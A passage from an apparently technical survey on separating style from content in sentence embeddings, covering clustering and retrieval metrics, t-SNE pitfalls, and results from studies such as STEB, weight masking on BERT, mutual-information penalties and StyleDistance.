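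A topic probe on the style part would detect the fault but not measure its size. In this noiseless example, the probe could score 100% whether the second number were 5 or 0.05, though at 0.05 topic would hardly affect the distances. Unlike probes, clustering and retrieval measure how much each kind of information affects the distances between embeddings.

### Grouping sentences without their labels

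To test the style part by clustering, a researcher hides the formality labels, groups the sentences by their vectors, and compares the groups with the labels. The k-means algorithm starts with *k* points as cluster centres. It assigns each sentence to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its sentences, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. Different starting points can give different groups, so it helps to run the algorithm several times. Agglomerative clustering starts with each sentence in its own cluster and keeps merging the two closest clusters until *k* remain.

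When there are two known styles, *k* = 2 is the natural choice. When the labels are unknown, researchers often choose *k* using the silhouette score, (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*), where *a* is a sentence's average distance to the others in its cluster and *b* is its average distance to the sentences in the nearest other cluster. They try several values of *k* and keep the one with the highest average score.

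Three measures compare the clusters with the labels. Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of clustering* defines purity as

purity = (1/*N*) Σₖ maxⱼ |ωₖ ∩ cⱼ|,

where *N* is the number of sentences, ωₖ is a cluster and cⱼ is a class, such as the formal sentences. In words, give each cluster the label of its largest class and count the share of sentences that this labels correctly.

Normalised mutual information, or NMI, is

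NMI = I(Ω;C) / {[H(Ω) + H(C)] / 2},

where Ω is the clustering and C the set of true classes. The numerator is the number of bits that a sentence's cluster provides about its class. The denominator averages the entropies of the clusters and the classes.

The Rand index, RI, considers every pair of sentences. A clustering treats a pair correctly if it puts two sentences of the same class together or two of different classes apart, and RI is the share of pairs it treats correctly. The adjusted version, which scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.adjusted_rand_score* computes, corrects this share for chance:

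ARI = (RI − expected RI) / (max RI − expected RI).

These are the scores for three ways of clustering 50 formal and 50 informal sentences:

| Clusters | Purity | NMI | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 formal and 5 informal; 5 formal and 45 informal | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| 26 formal and 24 informal; 24 formal and 26 informal | 0.52 | 0.001 | −0.01 |
| Every sentence in its own cluster | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.00 |

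For the NMI in the top row, a sentence's style has an entropy of 1 bit before its cluster is known. Inside a cluster with a 90/10 split, the remaining entropy is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits, so knowing the cluster reduces the uncertainty by 0.531 bits. The style and cluster entropies are both 1 bit, so dividing by their average gives an NMI of 0.531. For the ARI, the clustering correctly groups or separates 4,050 of the 4,950 pairs, an RI of 0.818. Random clusters of the same sizes would average 0.500, so the ARI is (0.818 − 0.500) / (1 − 0.500) = 0.64.

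Purity is easy to explain but can make a poor clustering look good. With two equal classes it can't fall below 0.5, and random clusters of 50 would average about 0.54 here, so the 0.52 in the middle row is a little worse than chance. If 90 of the 100 sentences were formal, putting all 100 in one cluster would give a purity of 0.90 and an NMI of 0.

As the bottom row shows, purity is also high when every sentence is in its own cluster. NMI penalises this only partly. According to the scikit-learn documentation, the V-measure, which equals this form of NMI when its two components have equal weight, rises for random labels as the number of clusters approaches the number of sentences, while the ARI stays around 0. The ARI is therefore safer for comparing clusterings with different numbers of clusters.

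The style part can score low against formality and still capture style, because the largest division among the sentences might be between those with and without capital letters. A researcher should also score the same clusters against topic. If they match topic better than formality, content is affecting how the style part arranges sentences.

### What a t-SNE plot can hide

Papers on disentanglement often illustrate their clusters with t-SNE, a method that draws high-dimensional vectors as points on a page and is designed to keep close neighbours close. Earlier analyses proved that it preserves round, well-separated clusters. The 2025 paper *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* examines the opposite risk, that a plot shows clusters where there are none. In one example, points that are all nearly the same distance apart appear as two distinct clusters. In another, a single badly placed point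 makes data that divides easily into two groups appear as a shapeless blob.

Even when the clusters in a t-SNE or UMAP plot are real, the distances between them may mean little. Jeon, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, reviewed 136 papers and found that analysts frequently use these plots to study relationships between clusters, although the plots often distort the original distances. Cluster size is also unreliable because t-SNE expands dense clusters and shrinks sparse ones. Someone who sees the formal sentences in a tight group far from the informal ones should therefore compute the scores from the original vectors before drawing conclusions about the style part.

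### Searching for the nearest sentence

Clustering suits style better than content in a corpus like GYAFC, where a content group may be just one sentence and its rewrite. Retrieval can test groups this small. The researcher takes one sentence as a query, ranks all the others by cosine similarity to it, and checks whether the top results match it in the property being tested, either style or content. Precision at *k* is the fraction of the first *k* results that match. Reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position of the first match, so a query whose first match is fourth scores 0.25. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of these scores over all queries.

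This test is stricter than the retrieval probe of Liu and colleagues, who trained two linear maps to align the vectors before looking for neighbours. Its results also depend heavily on the candidates, as in the matching task used in training. If the other candidates are unrelated sentences, a single shared word can be enough to identify the partner. Similarly, a style part can appear to work when it returns an informal sentence that shares the query's topic.

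### Good probe scores and poor neighbours

Vishnubhotla and colleagues used classifiers and retrieval to test several combinations of losses. They trained a small recurrent encoder and decoder from scratch, with 16 numbers in each part for PersonageNLG and 32 for the other corpora. During training, they deleted or replaced some input words and had the decoder restore the original sentence. They preferred this to a variational autoencoder, which often left one of the two parts unused.

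PersonageNLG's lists of facts made it possible to train a multi-task loss and an adversary for content as well as style. The experiments also included two losses that need paraphrases but no labels. One swaps the content parts of two paraphrases and requires the decoder to reproduce both original sentences. The other keeps the content parts of paraphrases more similar than those of randomly chosen sentences.

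In the table, the probe columns give F1 scores for the information that each part should lack. The last two columns give the share of style words that a sentence and its nearest neighbour have in common. Style words are all words outside the list of content terms.

| Losses added to reconstruction | Style from content part (F1) | Content from style part (F1) | Shared style words, neighbour by style part | Shared style words, neighbour by content part |
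|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| Multi-task loss and adversary for style | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Multi-task losses for style and content | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Multi-task losses and adversaries for both | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Paraphrase losses | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| Paraphrase losses and both style losses | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.87 |

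With the combined multi-task and adversarial losses, the score for predicting style from the content part fell from 0.96 to 0.23, close to the score of about 0.20 for guessing among five styles. The score for predicting content from the style part fell only from 0.73 to 0.60. The adversary for content seems to have contributed nothing to this drop, because the score was already 0.59 with the multi-task losses alone. For style, adding the adversaries lowered the score from 0.65 to 0.23.

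It is unclear how bad a score of 0.60 is, because the published tables don't include a baseline that ignores the vector. A sentence has several facts, some of which are probably common, so such a baseline could get a fair F1 score by always predicting the common ones.

The results for neighbours are stranger. After training with all the losses, the nearest sentence by the content part shared 85% of the style words, compared with 70% for the nearest by the style part, even though a classifier could barely predict style from the content part.

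Vishnubhotla and colleagues take this as evidence that style remains in the content part, and attribute it to the coarseness of the five personality labels. A content part could hide the personality while keeping much of the wording. A more flexible classifier might also have detected more style in the content part.

The measure may explain part of the result. The list of content terms consists of values such as "Indian" and "average", so words such as "rating" probably count as style. Two sentences that both report a restaurant's rating would then share a style word because they share a fact. This would favour the content part, whose neighbours shared 99% of the content labels after training with all the losses, compared with 85% before.

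Vishnubhotla and colleagues describe the improvements in retrieval as marginal. That seems fair for style, where the score for the style part's neighbours rose from 0.57 to 0.70 and hardly varied among the better combinations of losses. It is too harsh for content, where the score rose from 0.85 to 0.99, leaving almost no room for improvement. When training includes the style losses, their t-SNE plots show the style parts in five groups, one for each personality. The retrieval scores suggest that sentences within those groups are not arranged by their finer stylistic features.

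The paraphrase losses are encouraging for anyone with a parallel corpus, because they reduced style prediction from the content part to 0.28 without using style labels. But the content in the style part fell only from 0.73 to 0.70. The table doesn't support Vishnubhotla and colleagues' claim that the paraphrase model is a significant improvement over the best model trained on labels. Even with the style losses added, the paraphrase model is only 0.02 better on one kind of leakage and is 0.03 worse on the other.

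### Formality and the Bible translations

For GYAFC and the Bible, which have no lists of facts, Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared a basic model with one trained on both the paraphrase and style losses. Retrieval here means finding a sentence's paraphrases among the five sentences whose content parts are nearest to its own.

| Corpus | Style from content part, basic model (F1) | Style from content part, full losses (F1) | Paraphrase retrieval, basic model | Paraphrase retrieval, full losses |
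|---|---|---|---|---|
| GYAFC | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Bible | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.72 |

The Bible result is good on both tests. Guessing among eight equally common translations gives 0.125, so the classifier learned nothing useful from the content part. The retrieval score nearly tripled. Each verse has seven other versions, so a score of 0.72 means that three or four of the five nearest sentences were usually translations of the same verse.

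The GYAFC classifier scores are harder to interpret because both are below 0.50, the score expected from guessing between two balanced styles. If the F1 is an average over the two styles, a classifier that labels every sentence the same way gets 0.33, so the 0.35 may come from a classifier that does nearly that. The 0.43 would also mean that the classifier could detect little about formality in the basic model's content part to begin with. The improvement in retrieval from 0.20 to 0.49 is better evidence that the losses helped.

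If each sentence had only one partner, that partner could fill at most one of the five places, so precision could not exceed 0.20. A score of 0.49 is therefore possible only if sentences have several rewrites or if any match among the five counts as a success.

The parts were much less useful for generating text. The decoder combined the content part of one sentence with the style part of its paraphrase. The output's BLEU score, which measures its overlap with the intended sentence in short runs of words, was only 3.6 for GYAFC and 3.4 for the Bible. On PersonageNLG, the best model scored 0.39 out of 1 for shared content terms. One of its outputs turned a child-friendly Italian pub by the river into a coffee shop in the city centre that isn't child-friendly. A classifier could predict the facts from the same model's content part with an F1 of 0.92, so much of the error may come from the decoder.

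Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude from these results that useful parts require heavy supervision of both content and style. The personality labels clearly weren't enough to organise the fine detail of even PersonageNLG's artificial sentences. But these small networks learned English from each corpus alone, whereas a pre-trained encoder starts with a good deal of information about both wording and meaning, so we can't tell from these experiments how much supervision BERT would need.

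### Holding the conversation fixed

Style labels are coarse. Author identity is a much finer label and is freely available on most forums. *Same Author or Just Same Topic?* (Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen, 2022) used it to train RoBERTa to produce a style embedding. Each training example had three Reddit posts: an anchor, another post by the same author, and a post by someone else. The loss trains the network to place the anchor closer to the post by the same author than to the post by someone else.

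Authors have favourite subjects, so a network can often succeed at this task by recognising topics. Wegmann and colleagues therefore compared three ways of choosing the stranger's post: from the same conversation as the anchor, from the same subreddit (a Reddit forum on one subject), or at random. They built 210,000 training triples for each method and tested on authors who were not in the training data.

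The network trained with random strangers identified the right author in 77% of tests with random strangers, but only 59% when the stranger came from the same conversation. The network trained with strangers from the same conversation scored 70% and 68% on these tests, respectively. As in Liu and colleagues' experiments with Bible translations, the classifier that scored best on tests that matched its training data also depended most on content.

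Choosing strangers this way could teach a network the opposite shortcut, which is to treat a shared subject as a sign of different authors. All the strangers' posts came from the anchor's conversation, but only 27% of the authors' own second posts did. Wegmann and colleagues argue that their network didn't learn this shortcut to any great extent, because a network that had should do noticeably worse when strangers come from elsewhere, and theirs did slightly better.

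### Style or content

Wegmann and colleagues tested the embedding with a task they call STEL-Or-Content. For example, with sentences from GYAFC, the anchor could be "Gotta see both sides of the story", and the choice would be between its formal rewrite and "I'd say it is punk though". A style embedding should match the anchor with the remark about punk, even though the rewrite shares most of the anchor's words. The task is a variation on STEL, an earlier test in which the sentences in one pair of paraphrases must be matched by style to the sentences in another. Content can't help in STEL because the two pairs are unrelated.

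The 1,830 tasks cover formal and informal language, complex and simple language, contractions such as "didn't", and numbers substituted for letters, as in "nb3r". Guessing would score 0.50 on both versions.

| Feature tested | RoBERTa before training, style only | RoBERTa before training, style or content | Best trained model, style only | Best trained model, style or content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
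| Formality | 0.83 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Complexity | 0.73 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| Number substitution | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| Contractions | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| All tasks | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.42 |

Contractions are the clearest case of information that is in the vectors but has little effect on the distances between them. Before training, RoBERTa's vectors matched contractions correctly every time when content could not help, and never when a sentence with the same content was available. Even the best trained model succeeded in only 4% of the tasks that included such a sentence.

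Formality improved most, from 0.09 to 0.69. The overall score of 0.42 is still below chance, so shared content outweighed shared style in more than half of cases. A perfect score may be impossible, because the labels only establish that one sentence in each pair is more formal than the other. If "I'd say it is punk though" were much more formal than the anchor, the anchor's own rewrite could actually be closer to it in style than that sentence is.

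A high score also wouldn't be enough to show that an embedding encodes style, because an embedding that pushed apart all sentences with the same content would do well at choosing the remark about punk even if it didn't encode style. Wegmann and colleagues therefore interpret the score together with the original STEL test and the author tests. The same task can test a content part if the right answer is reversed.

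The embedding also lost some style information during training. The overall score on the original test fell from 0.80 to 0.71, mostly because of the complexity and number substitution tasks. However, Wegmann and colleagues examined 55 complexity tasks that the original RoBERTa got right but the trained models consistently got wrong, and judged 50 of them ambiguous or otherwise problematic.

### Clusters that turned on an apostrophe

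Wegmann and colleagues applied agglomerative clustering to 14,756 Reddit posts to find out what their best model treated as similar style. They chose seven clusters based on silhouette scores. Two posts by the same author fell in the same cluster 46.2% of the time, compared with 20.1% for random clusters of the same sizes.

They then read a few hundred posts from each cluster. In one, 90% of the posts used the curly apostrophe (’) instead of the straight one ('), compared with an average of about 0% in the others. In another, 97% lacked a final punctuation mark, compared with an average of 37% in the others. A third contained most of the posts with "i" in place of "I", and in a fourth, 72% of the posts had line breaks.

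The type of apostrophe is a reasonable clue to authorship because it often depends on a person's phone or keyboard settings, but it has little to do with how someone chooses to express an idea. The training task rewarded the use of any consistent feature that distinguished an author from the other people in the conversation, including curly apostrophes. Wegmann and colleagues add that features like this are the easiest to notice by hand, so the clusters may also reflect subtler habits they missed.

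Untrained RoBERTa produced much less useful clusters. One held 86.7% of the posts, and the few other interesting ones differed mainly in how long their posts were or whether they contained links.

### How current style embeddings compare

Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti (2026), in *STEB*, bring these tests together in the Style Text Embedding Benchmark, which has 96 datasets in seven languages. They evaluated 40 models on five tasks:

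- Clustering uses k-means with *k* set to the true number of labels, and scores the result by V-measure.
- Pair classification tests whether cosine similarity is higher for two texts with the same label, such as the same author.
- Retrieval searches for other texts by the same author and reports the MRR.
- Order alignment generalises the STEL test, with a second version that adds a distractor on the same topic in an unrelated style.
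- Probing trains a simple classifier to predict linguistic features, such as the amount of punctuation, from the frozen embedding.

The table compares eight models, with all scores multiplied by 100. The last column gives accuracy on order alignment with distractors, which Rivera Soto and colleagues use to measure independence from content.

| Model | Training | Clustering | Author retrieval | Probing | Independence from content |
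|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleDistance | Style, with synthetic parallel examples | 18.46 | 49.61 | 57.87 | 44.23 |
| Wegmann and colleagues' model | Authorship, with control of content | 15.28 | 45.87 | 52.54 | 32.31 |
| STAR | Authorship | 25.92 | 66.96 | 49.86 | 14.08 |
| LUAR-CRUD | Authorship | 19.65 | 77.64 | 53.75 | 10.57 |
| RoBERTa-base | Predicting hidden words | 12.59 | 50.63 | 61.32 | 10.27 |
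| DeBERTa-v3-large | Mainly detecting replaced words | 21.44 | 63.24 | 53.41 | 18.72 |
| E5-large-v2 | Similarity of meaning | 11.06 | 49.91 | 49.03 | 5.22 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Similarity of meaning | 2.67 | 35.17 | 42.96 | 24.10 |

RoBERTa-base has the highest probing score of all 40 models but scores only 10.27 for independence from content. A classifier can recover more information about linguistic features from its vectors than from those of any specialised style embedding, but the similarity between its vectors usually depends mostly on topic. Ranking the models by probing alone would put it above StyleDistance, which is far better for finding texts in a similar style on different subjects.

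Qwen3-Embedding-8B's score of 24.10 is comparatively high but probably doesn't reflect much sensitivity to style. When a task requires putting two of three texts in the right order, guessing succeeds one time in six, or 17%. A model whose similarities are nearly arbitrary can therefore outscore E5-large-v2, which consistently ranks texts on the same topic as similar. Qwen3-Embedding-8B has the lowest clustering score of the 40 models, which fits this explanation.

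The clustering scores are low for every model, even though the algorithm is given the correct number of clusters. STAR scores highest, at 25.92. The V-measure isn't adjusted for chance, so datasets with many labels and few texts per label may have inflated these scores.

Rivera Soto and colleagues publish two overall scores because no model is best at everything. The first averages over the datasets and tasks that researchers commonly use, many of which concern authorship. LUAR-CRUD scores highest on it with 50.82, just ahead of STAR. The second follows a definition of style that gives independence from content a third of the weight, and StyleDistance scores highest on it with 56.06.

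StyleDistance's advantage is partly due to its training data, which included two of the 11 datasets in the last column. Without those two, its lead over Wegmann and colleagues' model shrinks from about 12 points to about 2. Wegmann also helped to build the benchmark and devised the task behind that column, so tests of content independence from other groups would be useful.

A comparison of three difficulty levels in author verification shows that independence from content helps on the hard level, where topic doesn't help identify the author. On the easy level, where topic reveals the author, E5-large-v2 scores 88.54, LUAR-CRUD 86.60, and Wegmann and colleagues' model 79.39. On the hard level, Wegmann and colleagues' model scores highest at 65.56, followed by LUAR-CRUD at 61.23 and E5-large-v2 at 48.21, which is slightly worse than guessing.

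In the survey *Authorship Identification Under Domain Shift* (2023, updated September 2026), Wang reports that accuracy in identifying authors is only loosely related to the amount of stylistic information in a vector. Wang also warns that a model can be good at recognising formality but not authors, or vice versa. If BERT's embeddings were split into style and content by training on GYAFC, success at retrieving informal sentences would therefore not be evidence that the style part could be used to distinguish two informal writers.

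The treatment of long texts can change how models rank. In a multilingual test, Rivera Soto and colleagues found that the MSR model came first when they cut every document to a fixed length. When they divided the documents into chunks and averaged the vectors, StyleDistance and the model from Wegmann and colleagues did best.

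## Other ways to obtain the two parts

Adversarial training has two drawbacks for studying BERT's embeddings. Fine-tuning changes the embeddings being studied, and an adversary that learns too slowly can fail to detect style left in the content part. Other methods avoid one or both problems, but they need different kinds of data, and some produce only a style part or only a content part.

### Switching off weights with two masks

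Zhang and colleagues keep BERT's pre-trained weights at their original values and learn which of them to switch off. A mask is a grid of ones and zeros with the same shape as a layer's weights. If *h* is the layer's input, *W* its weights and *M* the mask, the layer computes

*h* · (*W* ∘ *M*),

where ∘ multiplies the numbers in matching positions. A weight whose mask entry is 1 works as before, and a weight whose entry is 0 drops out of the calculation. Zhang and colleagues learn one mask for each part, so every sentence gets two vectors. They also try masking the numbers that pass between layers instead of the weights. In both versions they mask only the last six layers.

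Each part is therefore a full-length vector rather than a slice of one, and a sentence has to pass through the upper layers twice. The change to the model is still substantial, even though the weights stay fixed. In BERT's smaller version, each mask involves a yes-or-no choice for each of the about 42 million weights in the matrices of the last six layers.

The masks learn from triplets of sentences, which a parallel corpus such as GYAFC could supply directly. Take "Gotta see both sides of the story" as the anchor, its formal rewrite as the match in content and "I'd say it is punk though" as the match in style. If *c*₀, *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the content parts of the anchor, the rewrite and the remark about punk, the triplet loss for content is

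max(‖*c*₀ − *c*₁‖ − ‖*c*₀ − *c*₂‖ + 2, 0),

where ‖ ‖ stands for the length of a vector, so that each term is a distance. The loss reaches zero only when the rewrite is closer to the anchor than the remark about punk is, by a margin of at least 2. If the two distances are 3 and 4, the loss is 3 − 4 + 2 = 1. The loss for the style part swaps the two sentences, so that the remark about punk has to be the closer one. An encoder that gave every sentence the same vector would have a loss of 2 on every triplet, so erasing everything doesn't pay.

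When both properties are labeled, Zhang and colleagues use the labels to build the triplets and add a classifier on each part, which works like the multi-task loss. They also add an overlap penalty, which is the number of weights that both masks keep, divided by the number of masked layers. The penalty encourages the two parts to use different weights, but it doesn't prevent leakage by itself, because two separate sets of weights can compute the same information.

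Gradient descent works by small changes, but a mask's entries can only be 0 or 1. Zhang and colleagues store a real number for each entry and set the entry to 1 when that number reaches a threshold. A small change in the stored number almost never changes the entry, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere and training would not change the mask. The straight-through estimate avoids this problem by computing the gradient for the mask entry, as if the entry could vary smoothly, and applying it to the stored number.

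Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the stored number is 0.52, the gradient is 0.3 and the step size is 0.1. The update gives 0.52 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.49, which is below the threshold, so the weight switches off. The gradient is only a crude estimate of the effect of removing the weight, because it measures the effect of weakening it slightly. But later steps can switch the weight back on if removing it was a mistake.

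### Film reviews and tweets

Zhang and colleagues tested the masks on labels they had deliberately correlated. In their training set of film reviews, 85% of those for dramas were positive and 85% of those for horror films were negative. The task was to predict sentiment from a part that should not contain information about genre. In a second training set, they linked the toxicity of tweets to the writers' self-reported race in the same proportions. Earlier work had found that classifiers often mistake African American English for toxic language.

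In the test sets, all four combinations of labels were equally common, so guessing would score 50% on each label. Leakage was measured by training a small neural network on balanced data to recover the genre or race from each frozen encoder's output.

| Method | Sentiment (%) | Genre leakage (%) | Toxicity (%) | Race leakage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John and colleagues' model, recurrent encoder | 62.1 | 59.0 | 66.4 | 86.6 |
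| John and colleagues' model, BERT encoder | 67.5 | 66.3 | 68.0 | 90.0 |
| BERT without fine-tuning | 82.3 | 81.5 | 68.2 | 76.8 |
| BERT with fine-tuning | 87.5 | 85.5 | 70.4 | 93.0 |
| BERT with gradient reversal | 86.8 | 80.3 | 70.2 | 67.0 |
| Masked weights | 88.0 | 72.0 | 70.4 | 59.8 |
| Masked activations | 88.0 | 79.0 | 71.4 | 63.5 |

Masking the weights gave the lowest leakage of any method that also did well on the main task. It left less genre and race information than pre-trained BERT had, so the masks removed some of what was already there. Ordinary fine-tuning raised race leakage from 76.8% to 93.0%, presumably because race was a good predictor of toxicity in the training data.

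The leakage is still considerable. With masked weights, a genre probe beat guessing by 22 points, compared with 38 points for the main sentiment classifier. Neither experiment separates style from content in the paraphrase sense, since a review's sentiment and genre are both part of its content. The experiment on tweets comes closer, because a probe for the author's race probably relies a good deal on dialect.

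### Whether the baselines had a fair chance

The results for John and colleagues' model are weak evidence about their losses. With BERT as its encoder, the model predicted sentiment about 15 points less accurately than BERT without any fine-tuning, so something in the training must have destroyed information that BERT started with. John and colleagues designed the model for single sentences from Yelp, where its style part reached 97.4% accuracy. Film reviews are usually much longer, so the decoder has more trouble reconstructing them, and weights chosen for Yelp may not suit them.

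Its low genre leakage of 66.3% isn't a success either, because the model retained barely more information about sentiment, which it was supposed to keep, than about genre. Its accuracy was 17.5 points above chance for sentiment and 16.3 points above chance for genre.

Gradient reversal is a more credible alternative. It kept accuracy on the main task within a point of ordinary fine-tuning and cut race leakage by 26 points, though it cut genre leakage by only about 5. Its results probably depend on how well the adversary suits the task. When Elazar and Goldberg tried stronger adversaries, the best ones left leakage up to 4.4 points lower than the standard one did. An improvement of that size here would close about half of the gap between gradient reversal and the masked weights.

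Zhang and colleagues report results under different settings only for the masks. Genre leakage ranged from 70.3% to 74.8% as they changed the margin of the triplet loss, and from 72.0% to 73.5% as they changed the number of masked layers. Even the highest of these figures is below the 80.3% for gradient reversal, so a lucky choice of mask settings doesn't explain the difference. A similar search over the adversary's weight would have made the comparison fairer.

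The triplets may matter as much as the masks. Every triplet built around a positive drama review contains a positive horror review and a negative drama review. These combinations are rare in the training data, so the triplet loss corrects much of the imbalance. Zhang and colleagues describe the gradient-reversal model as having a main-task loss and an adversary, and they don't mention triplets. If it had none, part of the masks' advantage came from better use of the labels. Adding the same triplet loss to the gradient-reversal model would have tested this.

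Another of their experiments supports that suspicion. They varied the link between sentiment and genre in the training data and measured the accuracy for sentiment in the worst of the four combinations:

| Sentiments among drama reviews in training | Fine-tuning (%) | Gradient reversal (%) | Masked weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 to 15 | 69.3 | 72.0 | 77.0 |
| 75 to 25 | 72.0 | 76.8 | 80.5 |
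| 50 to 50 | 86.0 | 87.0 | 85.3 |

Without the link, the masks did slightly worse than both alternatives. A parallel corpus has no such link, so someone with GYAFC shouldn't expect the masks to beat an adversary by the margins in the first table. However, the experiment measured only accuracy on the main task, so the masks may still leak less on balanced data.

In a third experiment, on separating grammar from meaning, Zhang and colleagues compared the masks more fairly, against a version of BERT in which the same triplet loss could change every weight. They made the triplets automatically. To get a sentence with the same meaning, they translated the original from English into Czech and back. To get one with similar grammar, they kept the function words, such as "the" and "of", and had BERT replace the others. The masked grammar part did better on two tests of grammar and, as intended, considerably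 worse than ordinary BERT on two tests of meaning. Here the masks were competitive with fine-tuning under the same supervision. The method also needed no labels, which makes it attractive when suitable triplets can be generated.

### Penalising dependence between the parts

An adversary removes one label at a time. Cheng, Min and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Disentangled Text Representation Learning with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, penalise any statistical dependence between the style part *s* and the content part *c*. For a sentence *x* with the style label *y*, they minimise

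I(*s*;*c*) − I(*c*;*x*) − I(*s*;*y*),

where I is mutual information. The first term makes the parts independent of each other. The others reward the content part for holding information about the sentence and the style part for predicting the label.

The objective comes from a measure of distance between variables called the variation of information, VI(*a*;*b*) = H(*a*) + H(*b*) − 2I(*a*;*b*). Like ordinary distances, it obeys the triangle inequality, so going from *s* to *c* by way of *x* can't be shorter than going directly:

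VI(*s*;*x*) + VI(*x*;*c*) ≥ VI(*s*;*c*).

The two sides are equal when *s* and *c* divide the information in *x* between them without overlap, which is the ideal split. The difference between the sides is 2H(*x*) + 2[I(*s*;*c*) − I(*x*;*c*) − I(*x*;*s*)]. Since the data fix H(*x*), training only has to lower the bracketed expression.

That expression is symmetric in *s* and *c*, so nothing in it makes *s* the style part. Locatello and colleagues proved this ambiguity for unlabelled data. Cheng and colleagues resolve it by replacing I(*x*;*s*) with I(*s*;*y*), where *y* is the style label. I(*s*;*y*) can't be larger than I(*x*;*s*), because *s* can't hold more information about the label than about the sentence.

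Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for high-dimensional vectors, so the method uses bounds. A classifier that predicts *y* from *s* gives a lower bound on I(*s*;*y*), and a decoder that rebuilds the sentence from *c* gives one on I(*c*;*x*). Lower bounds are enough for quantities that training should increase. For I(*s*;*c*), which it should decrease, Cheng and colleagues derive an upper bound, the average over sentences of

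*R*ⱼ = ln *p*(*s*ⱼ | *c*ⱼ) − (1/*M*) Σₖ ln *p*(*s*ⱼ | *c*ₖ),

where *M* is the number of sentences in the batch. The first term measures how well a sentence's own content part predicts its style part, and the second how well the content parts in the batch predict it on average. To save time, they replace that average with the value for one randomly chosen sentence. If the sentence's own content part gives its style part a probability density of 0.8 and the random one gives it 0.2, *R* is ln 0.8 − ln 0.2 = 1.39. If both give the same density, *R* is 0, and knowing the content part is no help in predicting the style part.

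A separate network has to learn *p*(*s* | *c*), and its training alternates with the encoder's, so the method is more like adversarial training than is apparent from the formulas. The proof of the bound assumes that the network's probabilities are the true ones. If the network doesn't keep up with changes in the encoder and fails to learn a pattern, *R* can be near zero while the two parts still share information, so a researcher needs new probes to check here too.

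The method does need less supervision. It requires a style label for each sentence, but no paraphrases and no word lists like those John and colleagues used to define content. However, it defines content only vaguely. Training the decoder to rebuild the whole sentence encourages *c* to encode all of it, including the words that express its style, while the penalty on dependence pushes those words out of *c*.

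Cheng and colleagues tested the method on positive and negative Yelp reviews, with a small recurrent encoder on top of fixed GloVe vectors. They measured leakage by comparing the content parts of positive reviews with those of negative reviews. The cosine distance between the two group averages was 0.063 for their method, 0.181 for their version of John and colleagues' model, and 0.217 for their method without the upper bound. The three systems ranked in the same order on three other measures, which compare the whole distributions.

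The generated text improved much less. When the systems combined the content of one review with the sentiment of another, 85.7% of the results had the intended sentiment, compared with 85.0% for John and colleagues' model. Overlap with the original review was also nearly the same (35.2 against 34.9). Human raters didn't assess John and colleagues' model, so the human ratings can't be used to compare the two.

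Removing losses one at a time had clearer effects. Without the upper bound, the share of rewrites with the right sentiment fell to 79.1% and the overlap fell to 27.5. With only the classifier on *s* added to the basic autoencoder, the share was 86.1% but the overlap was 16.4. This resembles John and colleagues' ablation, in which the style losses alone changed the sentiment but preserved less of the content.

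Cheng and colleagues don't report how accurately a new classifier could predict sentiment from the content part, so their figures can't be compared with the leakage percentages for the masks. They also didn't apply the method to a pre-trained language model. They could have in principle, because the objective depends only on the two parts, which two projection heads on BERT would provide. Anyone who tries this might copy their schedule, which raises the weight on the disentangling losses from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 over the first ten passes through the data. This gives the parts time to become informative before training starts to separate them.

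### Synthetic pairs for a style part

If a split is mainly used to search or compare texts by style, the content part may be unnecessary. *StyleDistance* describes a way to train a style embedding on its own, using parallel sentences written by GPT-4. The model wrote 100 pairs for each of 40 features, such as the active voice, contractions, formal tone and emojis. One sentence in each pair has the feature, and the other is a close paraphrase without it or with less of it. To vary the topics, the prompts took them from random web pages.

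Each triplet contains an anchor sentence, a second sentence that shares a feature with the anchor but differs in content, and a third that lacks the feature. In half the triplets, the third sentence is a paraphrase of the anchor. For example, an active sentence about a handbag has to end up closer to an active sentence about tropical diseases than to its own passive version. Mixing a few thousand pairs in this way produces about 320,000 triplets.

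The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to add to them. Half of the main version's training data came from the synthetic triplets and half from the Reddit posts that Wegmann and colleagues had used.

On the task in which shared style competes with shared content, the main version scored 0.29, compared with 0.22 for Wegmann and colleagues' model and 0.05 for untrained RoBERTa. These scores weight five features equally and include emojis, so the 0.22 isn't comparable with the 0.42 that Wegmann and colleagues reported for their own set of tasks. Guessing would score 0.50, so the main version still favored content most of the time. The exception was formality, on which it scored 0.72, compared with 0.20 for contractions and 0.15 for emojis.

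The researchers also tested how well the method handles styles outside its fixed list of features. A version trained only on synthetic data scored 0.31. Its score fell to 0.22 when they removed the tested features from its training data, and to 0.18 when they also removed related features. RoBERTa scored 0.05, so the method kept half of its gain even then, which is respectable for such a small dataset.

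The pairs seem good, though not perfect, as graduate students agreed with the intended labels 92% of the time. But the features include positive sentiment and offensive language, and it is hard to remove either from a sentence without changing its meaning somewhat. Someone who defines style as what varies between paraphrases should drop those features before training.

### Embeddings made of separate pieces

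Anand, Alshomary and McKeown (2026), in *iBERT*, change the architecture so that the embedding comes in pieces from the start. Each token in the vocabulary has eight sense vectors, which don't depend on the context. The rest of the network reads the sentence and decides how much of each sense vector to use at each position. The output for position *i* is

*o*ᵢ = Σⱼ Σₗ αₗᵢⱼ *c*(*x*ⱼ)ₗ,

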